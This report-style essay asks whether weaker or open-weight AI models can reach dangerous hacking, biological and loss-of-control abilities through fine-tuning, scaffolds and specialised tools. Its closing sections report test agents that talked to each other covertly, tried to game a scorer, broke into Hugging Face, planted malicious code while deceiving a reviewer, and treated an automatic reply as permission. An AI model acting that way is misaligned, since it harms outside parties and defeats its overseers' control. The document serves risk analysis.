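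The fine-tuning attack was also small, taking about 17 hours on two advanced chips that might cost around a hundred dollars to rent. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined could spend at least 10,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more training steps would cost very little. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle, since even the fairly harmless WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker would need expert help to assemble more dangerous material.

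Developers may be able to make filtered-out knowledge even harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical texts from the training data and also trained the model to predict them poorly. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. Their model had only a billion parameters, and they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering has a greater effect on larger language models, but only up to 1.8 billion parameters. It describes whether the same holds for specialised biological models as an open question.

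Partially filtering training data may achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. Filtering also works only on models that developers have yet to train, so it cannot change weights that people have already downloaded.

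### Dangerous, safe or untested

Whether older models are dangerous depends on who uses them. Direct laboratory evidence suggests that models from mid-2025 are unlikely to give novices a very large improvement in practical success, though a smaller improvement remains plausible. This offers some reassurance about older models but falls well short of showing that they are safe, particularly if many people try to use them for harm.

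The trial is much less informative about trained biologists. They are more likely to notice when a model is wrong, so they could get more from the same model, although they also need less help. The trial is also not very informative about an attacker who fine-tunes a 2026 open-weight model to help with an attack. The results for GLM-5.2 cover general science and the model's willingness to answer, so its practical value to an attacker is largely untested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst a model could do after realistic tampering.

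Repeating the trial with a fine-tuned open-weight model would answer part of the question, but it would require many more participants. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Even with about 76 people in each group, the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks of daily laboratory sessions. People could probably download a more capable model than the one being tested before a larger trial finished.

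## How far scaffolds, tools and inference compute lift weaker models

An attacker who can't train a model further may still be able to improve its performance. The attacker can connect it to tools, let it try many times and keep whatever works, divide a job among several copies, or give it longer to reason. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so people can use them on models released years ago.

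### Measuring the improvement in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for such methods, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C gets a certain score on a test, and an added method raises that score. If a model without the method would need computation C′ to reach the higher score, the gain is

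C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results to estimate the gains from such methods. A gain of 5 means that a method helped as much on a test as training with five times the computation. Most of the estimates were above 5 and many were above 20, though the team had little confidence in any single figure. Some methods needed a little fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

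Their examples cover all four of the attacker's options. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use tools including a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation. In a test of repeated attempts, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem and a fine-tuned copy picked the best one. The gain was more than 26, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce. They put the gain above 10 on a programming test for agents, a category that includes models that assign parts of a job to copies of themselves. Longer reasoning, which meant asking the model to work step by step, gave gains above 9 on many tests and usually helped larger models more.

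Anthropic's experiments, reported in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, are a more recent example of divided work. Agents searching 15 open-source projects found 21 flaws when each worked alone on its own part of the code, and 266 when they shared information. The cooperating agents used about four times as many tokens, so they found roughly three times as many flaws per token. But these agents ran on newer models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. In another experiment, where agents built a video game together, older models such as Opus 4.6 coordinated badly and produced poor results. Dividing the work may therefore help weak models less than strong ones.

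Compute-equivalent gains apply only to particular tasks. Toolformer, for example, had a translation tool but didn't get significantly better at translation. The measure also fails when a model can't do a task, such as playing Minecraft, at all without the scaffold.

If the cost of an ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a fivefold gain brings it within a small developer's reach about 11 months sooner, and a twentyfold gain about 20 months sooner. These figures are probably too high for current models, because developers have since trained tool use and long reasoning into the models themselves, so adding them from outside should help less. Consistent with this, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best scaffolds have lost some of their advantage in software engineering.

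The 2026 security tests mostly report success rates, which are hard to convert into compute-equivalent gains, but they show more directly what a scaffold can do for a weak model.

### When another attempt helps

If a model has a probability p of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Long tasks can gain even more from retrying individual steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 32-step attack about 3% of the time. If it can detect a failed step and retry it once, each step fails 1% of the time, and the model completes the attack about 72% of the time.

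Both calculations assume that the system can tell success from failure and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. The table shows how much the results depend on these assumptions. In every row, a single attempt has a 2% chance of success.

| Situation | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts and a perfect check | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Independent attempts, but the check also accepts 5% of failures | 2% | 15% | 29% |
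| Perfect check, but the model can solve only 4% of problems, each half the time | 2% | 4% | 4% |

In the middle row, the system stops at the first result that the check accepts. False successes outnumber real ones by more than two to one, so extra attempts can't raise the chance of a real success above 29%. In the last row, the model can't solve some of the problems, so extra attempts at those don't help.

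Repeated attempts suit hacking well because a computer can often check whether an exploit gives control of a test machine, which may take only seconds. A laboratory experiment can take days to fail and use up materials, so repeated attempts would help a weak model much less in laboratory work.

Using several different systems can solve more problems than using one, because they may fail on different problems. The security company TrendAI cites research in which different frameworks shared fewer than half of their successes. If two systems each solve half of a set of problems, together they solve half when they succeed on the same ones and three quarters when their successes are independent. Some of the benefit may come from ordinary software, since TrendAI's own system solved nearly a third of its exploit tasks without any AI.

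An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders have long relied on skilled attackers being too scarce to tailor attacks to ordinary targets. AI agents can attack thousands of targets and be profitable even at a low success rate. With a 2% chance at each of 1,000 websites, a criminal would expect to break into 20. This scale is a good reason to expect more crime, but it is less useful to someone who wants to shut down a particular power grid.

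### AISLE's test of small models

The best-known argument that scaffolds matter more than models came from Stanislav Fort, within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company that uses its own AI system to find and repair software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested cheap models on two flaws that Anthropic had publicised, one in the FreeBSD operating system and one in OpenBSD. The models received only the relevant code, with some explanation of its context, and answered in a single reply without tools.

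All eight models, most of them open-weight, found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was subtler because it depended on how the program compares very large numbers. Only gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, worked out the whole problem. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B labeled the code safe.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the code had been repaired. Fort gave six models the repaired code three times each, and only gpt-oss-120b always recognised that it was safe. Three models were wrong every time, so rerunning them or taking a majority vote would not have corrected them. A user learns very little from a tool that flags both broken and repaired code.

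Critics, including the security company Xint in *You Don’t Need Mythos. You Need a System* (2026), objected that AISLE had already done the hard part by choosing the code for the models to examine. Xint does agree with AISLE that the surrounding system is what matters. AISLE also gave the models hints, such as suggesting for the OpenBSD flaw that they consider what happens when the numbers wrap around, which is close to naming the problem.

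Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test without such help. Five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each had eight attempts to find each flaw when given the whole file. None identified either flaw fully and correctly. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. It pointed to the right part of the FreeBSD code seven times, but only after reporting a different problem. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function, which suggests that much of the models' success in AISLE's test came from having the search narrowed for them.

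Eight failures don't show that Opus 4.6 can't find the OpenBSD flaw. If it had a 10% chance on each attempt, it would fail eight times in a row about 43% of the time. When another security company, Vidoc Security, ran Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent, it found the flaw in three out of three runs, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. GPT-5.4 failed in all three. The companies used different instructions and software, so it's hard to say why Opus 4.6 succeeded in Vidoc's runs, but the contrast is strong evidence that the setup can matter as much as the model.

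Fort acknowledged that his test did not show that open models could find and exploit such flaws by themselves, and he called their results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He also accepted that building exploits might depend more on frontier models. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* overstated the test when it said that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples, because the models started from code that AISLE had selected. AISLE sells a system, so it benefits commercially if customers conclude that the system matters more than the model.

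### Searching a whole codebase

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection about selected code by having a small model examine all the code. He built a simple scanner in which a model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and checks its own findings several times. Running on GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, the scanner searched about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD in ten hours.

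Hundreds of reported flaws passed the model's own checks. Fort's team used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner had ranked highest, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. Another was a memory flaw about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team had not yet determined how serious it was. The small model had found new flaws without being told where to look, though it needed people and other AI tools to sort its reports. If those tools used stronger models, the result is weaker evidence of what a small model could do alone.

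Fort tested the scanner separately on Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw, using only the file that contained it. The smaller gpt-oss model found the flaw in two of three runs and raised no false alarm about it on the repaired version. In the earlier test, without the scanner, it had been wrong about the repaired code every time. The extra checks seem to have corrected that error but also made the model miss the real flaw once. Fort also reports that the scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

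clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outsider's attempt to repeat the result with two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, on about 50 files. Both missed the FreeBSD flaw at first. When the tester ran Gemma again on the relevant file, it found the flaw 17 times out of 17. With gpt-oss, the flaw survived the checking stage in 11 of 14 further tries. The first misses were mostly bad luck, the kind of failure that more attempts can fix.

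More attempts did not fix the false alarms. Gemma's first run produced 30 supposed flaws, only one of which was real, and it wasn't the one clearbluejar was looking for. In an added stage, the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. This cut the 30 to five, and in a separate test it kept the real FreeBSD flaw five times out of five. Clearbluejar sells a course on such methods, but also published the code and results so that others could repeat the test. This is probably the clearest example of a scaffold improving a weak model, because the added check was the only change.

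### Complete systems with cheaper models

Security companies have also tested cheaper models inside the systems they use for real work. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, runs agents against open-source web applications in which it has found flaws before. An agent has to explore the application, find a flaw and prove that the flaw can be exploited. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* found that Mythos Preview was still stronger than GLM-5.2, which performed like a strong closed model from several months earlier. XBOW argues that attackers can use any model that finds a working exploit before the cost becomes too high, even if it isn't the best one.

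Longer runs helped some cheaper models catch up. In XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle*, xAI's mid-priced closed model Grok 4.5 solved about 93% of the problems, slightly more than Mythos Preview within the range tested, though Mythos Preview was ahead on shorter runs. Several models scored above 90%, so the test may be too easy to separate them, and the result doesn't show that Grok 4.5 would match Mythos Preview on harder problems. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told CyberScoop that cheaper models had only recently become able to use the extra time. Half a year earlier, he said, an open model on a long and complex task "would just get lost".

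XBOW's tests also show why access to a working target is so useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better without an application's source code than the older GPT-5 did with it. CyberScoop quotes XBOW as explaining that success depended on proving a flaw against the running system. A model that can do this can reliably check its findings instead of guessing from the code alone.

In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security compared models inside a system of four agents, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The company built new web applications so that no model could have seen them in training, planted 14 flaws in each, and added realistic defences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The five closed models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, did no better than GLM-5.3 on average.

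With 14 flaws in an application, 93% and 86% correspond to 13 and 12, so DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 differ by about one flaw. A Security gave every model the same 100 leads, so the test compared how well they investigated leads, not how well they found them. The test included no Anthropic model, but its result is still useful to compare with Anthropic's benchmark for taking full control of a program, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed every task. A good scaffold let that model compete on web applications, but this is weak evidence about whether it could build a difficult exploit.

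Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* found an even larger reversal on one common type of web flaw that lets users access other people's records. An open-weight model found more of these flaws than Mythos did and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison was uneven, because Semgrep graded Mythos's answers differently and ran it through a product that looks for many kinds of flaws at once. Semgrep, which sells its own harness, also reported a big gap between models used alone and models in custom harnesses.

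### Scaffolds help frontier models too

People who think the danger is concentrated at the frontier can reply that strong models can use any improvement available to weak ones. A test by the security company Hacktron supports them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 49% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and 89% in Hacktron's harness. The open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 scored 69% and 60% in Hacktron's harness. Both scores were higher than GPT-5.5's in Codex, but at least 20 points lower than GPT-5.5's in Hacktron's harness.

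More inference compute doesn't necessarily narrow the gap either. When AISI gave open models more tokens, and when Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 more time, they didn't get any closer to closed models. XBOW's results with Grok 4.5 suggest that more compute can narrow the gap, perhaps because the stronger models XBOW tested had already solved most of the problems they could.

The reply works for the relative gap between models, which matters for predicting which developers will reach a new ability first or whether defenders can stay ahead by using the best models. It doesn't help with an absolute threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 65% on Hacktron's test. DeepSeek V4 in Hacktron's harness is above that level, while GPT-5.5 in Codex is below it. GPT-5.5 would score 89% in the same harness, but that doesn't make DeepSeek V4 less dangerous. The stronger system may help defenders, but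 only if they use it to repair the flaws before someone with the weaker one finds them.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a *safety buffer*, in which developers apply protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. If a scaffold might later add 20 points, a developer worried about a score of 65% would act at 45%. The developer of a closed model can adjust the buffer as better scaffolds appear. For an open-weight model, the buffer has to be large enough to cover every scaffold people will build after release, and nobody has a good way to estimate how large that is.

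### Which tasks have resisted

Scaffolds have improved weak models most at tasks that divide into small pieces and give quick feedback, such as searching thousands of files for fairly simple flaws or exploiting common flaws in web applications. The hacker who used Cairn broke into over 100 companies with this last kind of attack. The attacker loses little even if many attempts fail, and a successful one is usually easy to recognise.

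Scaffolds, tools and inference compute have helped much less where the model lacks a necessary skill or can't tell that it has made a mistake. Most of the small models misunderstood the OpenBSD flaw even when given the right code. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's long attack, and none of the open models Hacktron tried could adapt the PHP2Shell exploit. Better scaffolds may eventually overcome some of these failures, since few of the tests gave the weaker models anything like the time and money a determined attacker could spend.

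Scaffolds also did not enable weaker models to write advanced exploits. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 completed any task on Anthropic's exploit benchmark. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gained the skill through further training, not a better scaffold, and a few simple tools were then enough for it to attack Firefox.

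## Small specialised scientific models

Some of the models that worry biosecurity researchers are specialised scientific tools rather than general-purpose systems. A *biological design tool* is trained on biological data, such as gene sequences or protein structures, and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological objects. Similar tools in chemistry are trained on molecules. Such a tool may be very good at one scientific task, but it won't explain an experiment to a beginner or plan a project. Many of these tools come from universities and small teams, so supervision of the leading AI companies would not cover them.

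### Cheap models built on expensive data

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, is among the best-known scientific models. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training it cost about $1 million at 2021 prices, and that repeating the work on 2026 hardware could cost as little as $50,000. The leading general-purpose models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to train. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, an open-source model that matches the accuracy of the newer AlphaFold 3.

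The training compute of leading biological models is growing two- to fourfold a year, but a law that applies only to the largest training runs could still fail to cover many of these models. A lower compute threshold for biological models would cover more. However, GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute indicates a biological tool's capabilities or risk.

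The data used to train a model can cost far more than the training itself. AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that took scientists decades and about $12 billion to assemble, roughly 12,000 times the estimated cost of training the model. The archive is public, so a small developer can use it without paying for that work. But if a harmful ability required data that nobody had collected or published, cheaper computation would not be enough to develop it. Righetti and colleagues suspect that data may be a strong limit on dangerous abilities, though they expect this to vary between biological problems.

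### From candidate molecules to working genomes

The best-known warning came from chemistry, where a drug-discovery experiment by Urbina and colleagues (2022) produced more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. A model that predicts toxicity normally helps chemists avoid harmful molecules, but someone can use the same predictions to look for them. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, describes the results as "blueprints for plausible novel toxic chemicals".

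A design doesn't show that a chemist could make the substance or that it would be as poisonous as predicted. The list included known chemical weapons, which suggests that the predictions were at least partly right. But the number of designs mainly shows how quickly a model can generate them, and somebody would still have to work out which ones would work.

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The models were trained on genetic sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text. Laboratory tests yielded 16 working viruses, some of which performed better than others. One used a protein from a distant evolutionary relative to package its DNA, so the models had done more than make small changes to a familiar virus.

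This was a considerable advance on the design tools Sandbrink described in 2023, which could create only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. In a genome, many genes and proteins have to work together. But Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* explains that the team gave the models a very well-studied bacteriophage as a guide, and that bacteriophages don't infect people.

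Designing a virus with a chosen effect on human health would be a much larger step. According to a summary of *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report from the US National Academies, biological models still had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. The bacteriophage experiment is consistent with this, because its researchers could test their designs on bacteria in a laboratory, whereas an attacker would have no comparably quick and safe way to test what a new virus does to people. The tests of scaffolds for language models showed that repeated attempts are far less useful without a good check.

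### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

Turning a biological design into something physical generally requires synthetic DNA. Many DNA suppliers voluntarily screen orders for sequences associated with known dangers. In 2023 Sandbrink warned that design tools could weaken this defence by giving a harmful protein an unfamiliar sequence.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested on a computer whether AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins could evade biosecurity screening. They generated more than 75,000 variants with open-source design software, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The screening programs could not reliably detect them. The researchers then worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to improve the programs (*The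 Paraphrase Project*). After these changes, the programs caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

The remaining 3% may not all be dangerous. A variant that escapes detection is useful to an attacker only if it still works, and changing a protein enough to disguise it may also damage it. The study did not establish how the redesigned proteins would behave in the real world.

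In this episode, researchers used the lag before an attack to prepare, finding the weakness and repairing much of it before publishing. Frontier models had little to do with the problem or the solution. Anyone could obtain the design software, and companies that make DNA provided the protection.

The repair helps to recognise altered versions of proteins already known to be dangerous, but a harmful protein unlike any of them would be harder to catch. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge. Teran, writing for the non-profit NTI, notes the same concern about relying on sequence matching. She also describes a US bill that would require DNA companies to screen orders and verify customers' identities. Mandatory screening would still help with companies that now choose not to check.

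### How many tools are worrying

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have made the broadest attempt to count AI-enabled biological tools and assess their risks. They found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering and vaccine design, and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They gave each of the 57 a single score based on its potential for misuse, maturity and availability.

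RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need individual follow-up. The remaining 29 required no immediate action. Over 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, were open source.

The 13 Red tools make up 23% of those assessed, but the share among all 1,131 is probably much lower, because the researchers deliberately chose advanced tools. A Red rating means that a tool deserves closer attention. It isn't an estimate of how likely someone is to cause harm with the tool.

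The index calls the 57 finalists "frontier" tools, but only in the sense that each is among the most advanced at a particular biological task. They come from 24 countries, so supervising a handful of leading AI companies would cover only a small share of them.

The results may also be going out of date. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the study. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building a successor that will track new tools continuously. It plans to publish summaries and share the more detailed assessments only with trusted governments.

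### More attackers or worse attacks

Sandbrink argued that language models mainly lower the barriers to an attack by making existing abilities available to more people, while design tools mainly increase the harm an attack could do by extending what skilled people can achieve. This distinction still shapes much of the debate. He warned that design tools might eventually make it possible to create pathogens worse than any found in nature, but described the risks as largely speculative.

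He also worried about states. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. If better design made such weapons more predictable, governments might find them more attractive. A government with its own scientists and laboratories would have little need for a chatbot's advice, so safeguards on frontier language models would do little to stop it.

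A simple example shows why the two effects are worse together. Suppose one group can carry out an attack with an expected harm of 1 unit. Language models enable four more groups to carry out the same attack. Design tools make an attack five times as harmful, but only for groups that can use them. All the groups are equally likely to attack.

| Situation | Groups able to attack | Total expected harm |
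|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of AI | 1 | 1 |
| Language models only | 5 | 5 |
| Design tools only | 1 | 5 |
| Both, but only the original group can use the tools | 5 | 9 |
| Both, and every group can use the tools | 5 | 25 |

The numbers are invented, but the difference between the last two rows illustrates what an AI agent could add by operating the tools for people who couldn't use them alone. Sceptics have most reason to doubt this addition. They can point out that a design tool helps with one stage of an attack and leaves the practical work and materials to the attacker. If the four new groups can't do the laboratory work, a better design doesn't help them, and the total falls back to 5.

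Sandbrink accepted much of this. He considered terrorism with a specially designed pathogen unlikely, because few people want to carry out such an attack and designing the pathogen would take considerable skill, time and resources even with AI. He expected better AI assistants to reduce these barriers, though he thought they might do little for manual skills such as pipetting.

Later evidence partly supports him. The trials with novices suggested that AI helps more with biology done on a computer than with laboratory work, so an agent is most likely to help with the part that a design tool already does. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, likewise considers lower barriers the most immediate risk of misuse, and attributes the wider risk to a combination of frontier models, biological data and manufacturing.

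### When an agent operates the tool

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects biologists to put more of their questions to AI agents, which will run several narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language. This could make specialised tools much easier to use. It could also make the general-purpose agent the most important part of the combination, which would give its developer some control over the risk.

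*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at RAND of seven leading language models, some of them open-weight. All seven could identify biological tools suited to particular functions, and many scored about 80%. They did worse when a question described a realistic research scenario and they had to work out which functions it required.

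The researchers then had agents operate two biological tools. The agents could carry out the tasks, but most could not do so consistently, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working independently. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to know what to tell an agent.

Unreliable agents are a serious obstacle in longer projects because small error rates build up, as they do in long cyberattacks. A modestly better agent could therefore make a large difference, which is a good reason to watch the best agents closely.

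But the most capable agent isn't necessarily the most useful to an attacker. Lee and colleagues found that leading closed models frequently refused the riskier requests, or that filters blocked them, so an attacker might do better with a somewhat less capable open-weight model that complies with such requests. The refusals also make it harder to tell from these tests how much more the closed models could have done without safeguards.

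Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that an agent can lower barriers without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise needed to use what already exists. That seems to require a competent agent, but not the best one. The Forum also expects agents to increase the maximum possible harm, for example by coordinating several tools in complex design work. The strongest agents are more likely to have an advantage there, at least until open-weight models catch up.

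The risk from the combination is therefore concentrated at the frontier only for tasks that open-weight agents can't yet do. Open-weight agents can apparently already choose a suitable biological tool. They may not yet be able to run a long series of tools reliably, but in that case controls on closed agents would give only temporary protection. Those controls also wouldn't stop trained scientists who can run the tools themselves.

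Safeguards inside the biological tools may not fill the gap, because experiments cited by the Forum suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum recommends combining controls on models, agents and tools with protections such as DNA screening. Its members build frontier models, so it has an interest in sharing responsibility with others, but DNA screening would work whichever model an attacker used.

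### Restricting the data

Agents may also help people change tools or build new ones. Some developers leave dangerous material out of a tool's training data, as the makers of Evo 2 did with viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. In a small demonstration, one of the three GovAI authors, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent to undo part of this safeguard in a weekend. Righetti and colleagues think the altered model adds little risk, because better models are already public, but they conclude that developers can't rely on filtering training data alone.

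The coding agent never refused the work, so a leading AI company could have made this attempt harder. Such a safeguard might not help for long. The demonstration took place in March 2026, so if open models followed by their usual four to eight months, people would be able to download an equally capable agent by November. GLM-5.2's weaker results in software engineering suggest this could take longer.

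If coding stops being a major obstacle, access to data becomes more important. Righetti and colleagues support a 2026 proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues for tiered access. Researchers would have to prove their identity and have their intended use approved before receiving the most worrying new datasets. Steph Guerra of RAND favours a similar system in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). She wants large projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, but wants the datasets most open to misuse to go mainly to legitimate scientists.

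*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes applying the same approach to the tools themselves. Voluntary precautions have a poor record so far. More than 100 researchers endorsed a commitment to test biological models for safety before release, but developers ran such tests for fewer than 2.5% of releases, according to a count cited by Righetti and colleagues.

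Restricting data also has a downside, since open data has helped biologists make discoveries and develop treatments. Restrictions would work best for datasets that scientists have not yet published. Pharmaceutical companies already keep much of their data private, but universities and public research institutes release a great deal and would have to decide what to restrict before publishing.

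## Whether loss of control needs a frontier model

The *asymmetry argument* holds that loss of control takes a more capable model than misuse does. It has four steps:

1. In misuse, the model only has to provide what the person lacks, so a mediocre model may be enough.
2. A system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it has to do everything itself, while they try to stop it.
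3. Those people can also use other AI systems against it, including stronger ones.
4. So a model well behind the frontier could help a criminal long before it could escape its own operators.

If this is right, the leading developers could limit loss of control by being careful, even though they can't limit misuse that way. But someone might release a system on purpose, and then its operator would not be trying to stop it. The argument also assumes that the system has to defeat everyone who opposes it, which it would need to do to seize power but not to survive. Simple computer worms have survived for years even though the people trying to remove them are far more capable.

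Depending on the scenario, a system would need some or all of the following:

- a tendency to act against its overseers' wishes
- a way past any restrictions on it
- the ability to copy itself, or to keep running in some other way
- computing power, and perhaps money to pay for it
- enough skill at long tasks to keep going as people respond
- for a takeover, the ability to beat stronger AI systems

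An open-weight model doesn't have to steal its own weights, because its developer has published them, and it may run on a computer where nobody restricts or monitors it. A leading closed model has a different advantage, since its developer may let it work on valuable internal systems. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a 2024 post, argues that an AI system could do catastrophic damage through sabotage at roughly human-level ability, which was well beyond the models of the time but short of superintelligence. Sabotage also requires an organisation to trust the system with important work.

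### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit software flaws and had turned off some of its safeguards. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

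Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because it might help the group.

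Cooperation seems to have made the agents more capable. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR thinks the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Weaker models might find it harder to cooperate, since Anthropic's older models coordinated badly when they built a video game together.

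The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July. Its staff had investigated related activity in late June and advised that the test could continue. So the agents' success depended partly on people missing or underestimating the warning signs.

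The agents acted against their developer's wishes for days, but the incident doesn't show that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down. They were still running on OpenAI's computers. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and the attack faded. They were trying to pass a test, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

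Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol, so size probably doesn't explain why it was more active. Training may be a better explanation, because OpenAI trained the internal model when agents could already leave one another messages, and the model may have learned to look for them.

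METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the internal model. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report.

### Unrequested attacks in AISI's tests

AISI discovered a similar problem in its own tests that month. It had given seven models a hacking challenge, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unrequested action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing.

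Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned action, compared with one of Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. Those five models are probably less prone to this than Mythos 5, but even if their true rate were the same as Sol's, there would be more than a one in four chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs. The runs were also not fully independent, because later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left behind.

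AISI later built a simulation to study this behaviour safely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

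This is the best evidence that the problem gets worse towards the frontier, but it measures only completed attacks, so GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it didn't try or because it couldn't finish. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It may have behaved differently if it realised it was in a simulation.

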